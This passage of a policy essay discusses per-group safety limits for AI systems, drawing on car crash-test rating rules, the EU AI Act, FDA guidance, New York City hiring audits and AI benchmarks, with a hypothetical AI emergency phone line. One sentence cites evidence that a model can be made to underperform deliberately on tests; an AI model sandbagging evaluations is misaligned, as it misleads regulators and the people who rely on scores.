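A standard can also combine the two approaches. Under Euro NCAP's *Overall Assessment Protocol* (2026), a car gets separate scores for safe driving, crash avoidance, crash protection and safety after a crash. It needs at least 80% in each for five stars, which Euro NCAP calls the "worst score principle". The threshold is lower for crash avoidance in 2026 and for safe driving in 2026 and 2027. But a surplus of up to five points in one area can make up for a shortfall in a neighbouring one.

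Within each area, however, the points are added together. Autotouring (2026) reports that the BMW iX3 scored 86% for crash protection and received five stars, although it scored only 64% for protecting pedestrians and cyclists, with 17% for the pelvis. It made up the difference by earning more than 90% of the other crash protection points, nearly all of which concern people inside the car. If pedestrians and cyclists had been a separate area with the same thresholds, the iX3 would have received three stars.

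Euro NCAP limits this kind of trade with rules it calls backstops. A car can't get a fifth star if a critical body region, such as an occupant's head or chest, has the worst possible result in a physical test. This rule didn't block the iX3 because Euro NCAP's *BMW iX3* (2026) rates chest protection for the small female driver as marginal, a low grade but not the worst.

The backstops matter more under the 2026 rules because a good result in one seat can now offset a bad one in another. Euro NCAP used to base its adult score on the worse of the driver's and passenger's results for each body region. It now scores each seat separately, which Ellway and colleagues say was necessary because dummies of several sizes now use the same seat in different tests. Buyers can also learn more about how well a car protects people of each size.

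### What AI rules require

The European Union's AI Act comes closest to requiring results for each group by law. It applies its strictest duties to "high-risk" systems, such as those used in hiring, education and policing, which generally don't include ordinary chatbots. Article 10 requires the data to be sufficiently representative of the people the system will be used on, and to be checked for bias that could harm their health, safety or rights. Under Article 13, the instructions must state how well the system performs for specific groups "when appropriate". Article 15 requires an appropriate level of accuracy but gives no figure, either overall or for any group.

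These duties don't apply yet because the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744*, published on 24 July 2026, amended the Act to postpone them. They will apply to systems for uses such as hiring from 2 December 2027 instead of 2 August 2026, and to AI safety components in products such as toys and medical devices from 2 August 2028. Cooley's *Digital AI Omnibus Delays Key Deadlines, Introduces New Rules* attributes the first delay mainly to the late arrival of technical standards. Those standards could still define "appropriate" numerically for each group.

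The same amendments make it easier to find out who is in each group. A new Article 4a, reproduced in artificialintelligenceact.eu's *AI Act Documents*, lets developers of high-risk systems process sensitive personal data, such as ethnicity or health, where this is strictly necessary to detect and correct bias. Orrick's *EU AI Act Update* (2026) lists a wider legal basis for this work among the main changes. Developers will find it harder to argue that privacy law prevented them from checking for bias.

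The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) reviews medical devices that use AI. Its draft guidance of January 2025 recommends that makers report performance by sex, age, race, ethnicity, hospital and type of equipment. The guidance sets no common performance limit for each group, which would be difficult for devices as different as a heart monitor and a cancer detector. But an FDA reviewer can ask for more evidence or approve the device for a narrower group of patients.

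New York City requires employers that use automated hiring tools to commission an independent audit every year and publish a summary. The auditor calculates the tool's selection rate for each sex, each racial or ethnic group, and each combination of the two, then divides each group's rate by the highest rate. The city sets no minimum for this ratio, so employers can keep using a tool with very unequal results, though other discrimination laws still apply.

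The auditor may leave a group out of the ratios if it makes up less than 2% of the data, but must justify this and still publish the group's size and selection rate. A minimum number of people would work better than a percentage, which is a poor test of whether there is enough data. In an audit of 100,000 applicants, a group of 1,900 could be left out despite having plenty of data, while a group of 12 in an audit of 500 would have to be included even though it is too small to say much about.

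AILuminate, from the industry consortium MLCommons, is a voluntary safety test for chatbots. It covers 12 kinds of hazard, from violent crime to suicide, and grades a system from "poor" to "excellent". Most grades depend on how often the system gives unsafe answers compared with a reference system. A buyer can see a grade for each hazard, but not a separate grade for teenagers or older users.

| Rule | Results for each group? | Limit for each group? |
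|---|---|---|
| US frontal crash standard | Yes, for the specified dummies | Yes |
| EU AI Act, high-risk systems | Yes, when appropriate | No figure |
| FDA draft guidance | Recommended | No common figure |
| New York City hiring audits | Yes, with exceptions under 2% | No |
| AILuminate | By hazard, not by type of user | No |

The White House accord of September 2026 may add another rule. Minimum standards for AI companies' internal controls are due by 31 January 2027, according to *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor* (Reuters, 2026). It is not yet clear whether those standards will mention groups.

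### What a test score can certify

A limit for each group is useful only if the test score is reliable evidence of how the system will treat that group. Koyejo, in *Compass and certificate*, distinguishes between two uses of a benchmark, a standard test for comparing AI models. Developers use it as a compass, to see whether a new model is better than the last. Regulators would need it to serve as a certificate, showing that a system is good enough to release.

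Koyejo's main example is an experiment in which researchers built a fresh version of a well-known image recognition test. Models' accuracy fell by 11 to 14 percentage points on the new test, but their ranking hardly changed. The old test was still a good guide to which model was better, although it overstated how good they all were. An approval rule with a fixed limit depends on knowing how well a model performs. It would also need to know this for every group, since an average drop of 12 points could be 5 points for one group and 30 for another.

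A developer that misreads a benchmark during development mostly wastes its own time and money, but Koyejo points out that when a regulator relies on a misleading score, the harm falls on people who had no part in the test. A company can also try a product on its own staff before committing to it, while a regulator often has to decide from evidence that the company had a strong incentive to make look good.

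Current safety benchmarks are far from ready to certify that a system is safe. Yu, Engelmann and colleagues (2026) reviewed 210 of them in *How should AI Safety Benchmarks Benchmark Safety?* In 79%, the main or only result was the share of answers that passed or failed. Only 36 distinguished between more and less severe harm, and only 14 of those gave a principled reason for their scale. Only five covered problems that are well documented elsewhere but that safety tests usually ignore, a category that includes unequal harm to vulnerable groups. Yu and colleagues calculate that two systems with similar scores can differ about tenfold in real-world risk, depending on how often the dangerous requests occur.

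Weidinger, Raji and colleagues (2025), in *Toward an evaluation science for generative AI systems*, similarly conclude that today's benchmarks and audits can't give assurances about performance for different groups of users. The EU expects benchmarks to help show compliance with the AI Act's accuracy rules, but Eriksson, Purificato and colleagues (2025), European Commission researchers writing in a personal capacity, urge caution in *Can We Trust AI Benchmarks?* They cite evidence that developers can deliberately make a model underperform on a test, and that scores on many safety benchmarks rise with a model's general ability, so a better safety score may mean only that the model is more capable.

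Regulators can still set a limit for each group, but they should start with narrow uses, where they can define a failure and check the test against what happens to real people. They could limit missed emergencies on a telephone line, for example, but "safety" for a general chatbot is still too broad to test this way.

### Less harm in total, or no one put at greater risk

The case for approving the AI telephone line is that delay would do more harm overall. Each year, the system would miss 1,900 fewer emergencies than the nurses among fluent English speakers and 200 more among people with limited English. If the developer needed six months to fix the language problem, keeping the nurses on until then would mean about 850 more missed emergencies overall than releasing the system at once. The people harmed by delay are just as real as those harmed by a new machine, though they are harder to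 picture. Someone who didn't know which group they would be in would choose the AI system because it halves their risk.

Nidhi Kalra and David Groves (2017) made a similar case for self-driving cars in *The Enemy of Good*, a RAND Corporation study. They compared releasing the cars when they were 10% safer than human drivers with waiting until they were 75% or 90% safer. Early release saved more lives in nearly every scenario, sometimes hundreds of thousands.

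Philip Koopman, a self-driving car safety engineer at Carnegie Mellon University, and William Widen argue in *Redefining Safety for Autonomous Vehicles* (2024) that reducing total harm is not enough to make a system acceptable. It must also avoid shifting risk onto vulnerable people, such as pedestrians. Fewer passenger deaths do not compensate a pedestrian who never rides in a robotaxi for a greater chance of being hit. The callers with limited English are in a similar position. They know which group they are in, and the health service would be doubling their risk to help other people.

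Koopman also argues that a good record doesn't excuse negligence. A human driver who passes a stopped school bus gets no credit for years of careful driving, and the same should apply to Waymo's cars, even though they injure far fewer people than human drivers do. Also, once a regulator has approved a product on its average safety, the developer has less reason to fix a fault that affects 5% of users.

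However, a rule that no group may ever become worse off would be too strict if taken literally. If nurses missed 0.1% of one group's emergencies and the AI system missed 0.2%, the rule would block a large improvement for everyone else to preserve that group's very small advantage. It seems better to set a maximum failure rate for every group and look closely at any group whose risk rises substantially.

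The dispute also matters less when the service can treat the groups separately. If the AI system took calls from fluent English speakers and nurses took the rest, together they would miss 1,400 emergencies a year. That is fewer than either would miss if it took every call, and the miss rate for every group would be below the 5% limit. The service would have to recognise who needs a nurse, but it could make some mistakes, because the miss rate for callers with limited English would reach 5% only if a quarter of them went to the AI system.

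A self-driving car can't be limited to certain pedestrians, so protecting each group can conflict with saving the most lives. NHTSA faced this conflict when it chose 25 over 30 mph for its unbelted crash test, protecting the people who had been most at risk even though the choice might save fewer lives in total. If the telephone line couldn't be split, refusing the AI system indefinitely would be hard to defend, because the health service would be accepting 1,900 missed emergencies a year to prevent 200. A short delay, or an approval that lapses unless the developer fixes the fault by a set date, would be much easier to justify.

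### Making everyone equally badly off

Philosophers have long raised a "levelling-down" objection to equality as a goal. If a rule requires only that groups do equally well, a developer can satisfy it by harming the group that does best. The AI telephone line would meet such a rule if it missed 8% of emergencies in every group. It would then miss 8,000 emergencies a year instead of 1,600, and callers with limited English would be no better off.

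Mittelstadt, Wachter and Russell (2023), in *The Unfairness of Fair Machine Learning*, argue that many methods for making AI systems fairer in practice narrow the gap between groups by making results worse for the better-off group. New York's ratio can be improved the same way. If a hiring tool selects 40% of men and 20% of women, the ratio of the women's rate to the men's is 0.5. Cutting the men's rate to 25% raises the ratio to 0.8, the minimum under the usual American rule of thumb, without selecting any more women.

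A minimum level for each group avoids this. Under a 5% limit, making the system worse for younger callers can't help it pass, so the developer has to improve it for callers with limited English. Mittelstadt and colleagues recommend minimum levels for this reason.

Minimum levels can still make a system worse for the majority. An engineer who works on one group's failures has less time for another's, and sometimes one design has to serve everybody, as with an air bag or a face recognition threshold. But the majority's loss protects other people, so it is easier to justify than a loss that helps no one. Minimum levels also allow large gaps to remain, since a system that failed 0.1% of one group and 4.9% of another would pass. A regulator could lower the limit over time, as the technology improves.

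### When there is little evidence about a group

Suppose the developer has tested the telephone system on thousands of fluent English speakers but only ten people with limited English. The regulator doesn't know whether the failure rate for people with limited English is 1% or 20%. The regulator has four main options.

A regulator can approve the system only for the groups with good evidence. The FDA does something similar when it clears an imaging program for adults but not for children. The developer loses some sales, which gives it a reason to collect the missing evidence, and the excluded group keeps whatever service it had before. If there was no earlier service, that group suffers most of the harm. The system can also still be used on the excluded group, because doctors in the United States may legally use a device on patients outside its approved group.

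It is cheaper for the developer to sell the system to everyone with a stated exclusion, such as "not tested with callers who have limited English". This is better than no warning, but it leaves the risk with the group and expects its members to protect themselves. Callers with limited English need this warning most and are the least able to read it. A warning in a car's manual is even less useful to pedestrians, who are unlikely to see it.

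Monitored release provides evidence about real use that no laboratory test can fully match. Weidinger and colleagues give the example of Covid-19 vaccines. Reports to an American database of side effects helped reveal cases of heart inflammation. Health officials then issued a warning and changed the dosing advice for the group most affected, males aged 12 to 17, without having to withdraw the vaccine from everyone else.

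Under this approach, the first people in the group to use the product are harmed if it proves unsafe for them, so the regulator should decide in advance when to stop. For example, it could pause the telephone system for callers with limited English if the system missed 20 or more of their first 300 emergencies, which would take about three weeks to arrive. If the system's true miss rate were 8%, this rule would pause it about five times in six, after roughly 12 more missed emergencies than the nurses would have had. If the true rate were 4%, the same as the nurses' rate, the rule would wrongly pause the system about 2% of the time. The rule works only if someone finds out quickly that a caller whom the system told to stay at home was seriously ill. Monitoring offers much less protection against failures that take years to discover.

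The last option is to require more testing before release. The developer pays for the tests, and everyone who would have benefited from the system has to wait. The wait need not be long, since by the 3/n rule about 60 tests without a failure would put the upper limit on the group's failure rate at 5%. But a system with a true failure rate of 1% would have only a 55% chance of passing all 60, so it makes sense to plan a larger test that allows for a few failures. If the group's members speak 20 languages and each language needs its own result, the minimum rises to 1,200 tests, with qualified people to write and grade them in every language. In the meantime, the regulator could let the AI system take calls from fluent English speakers and add each language as its results come in.
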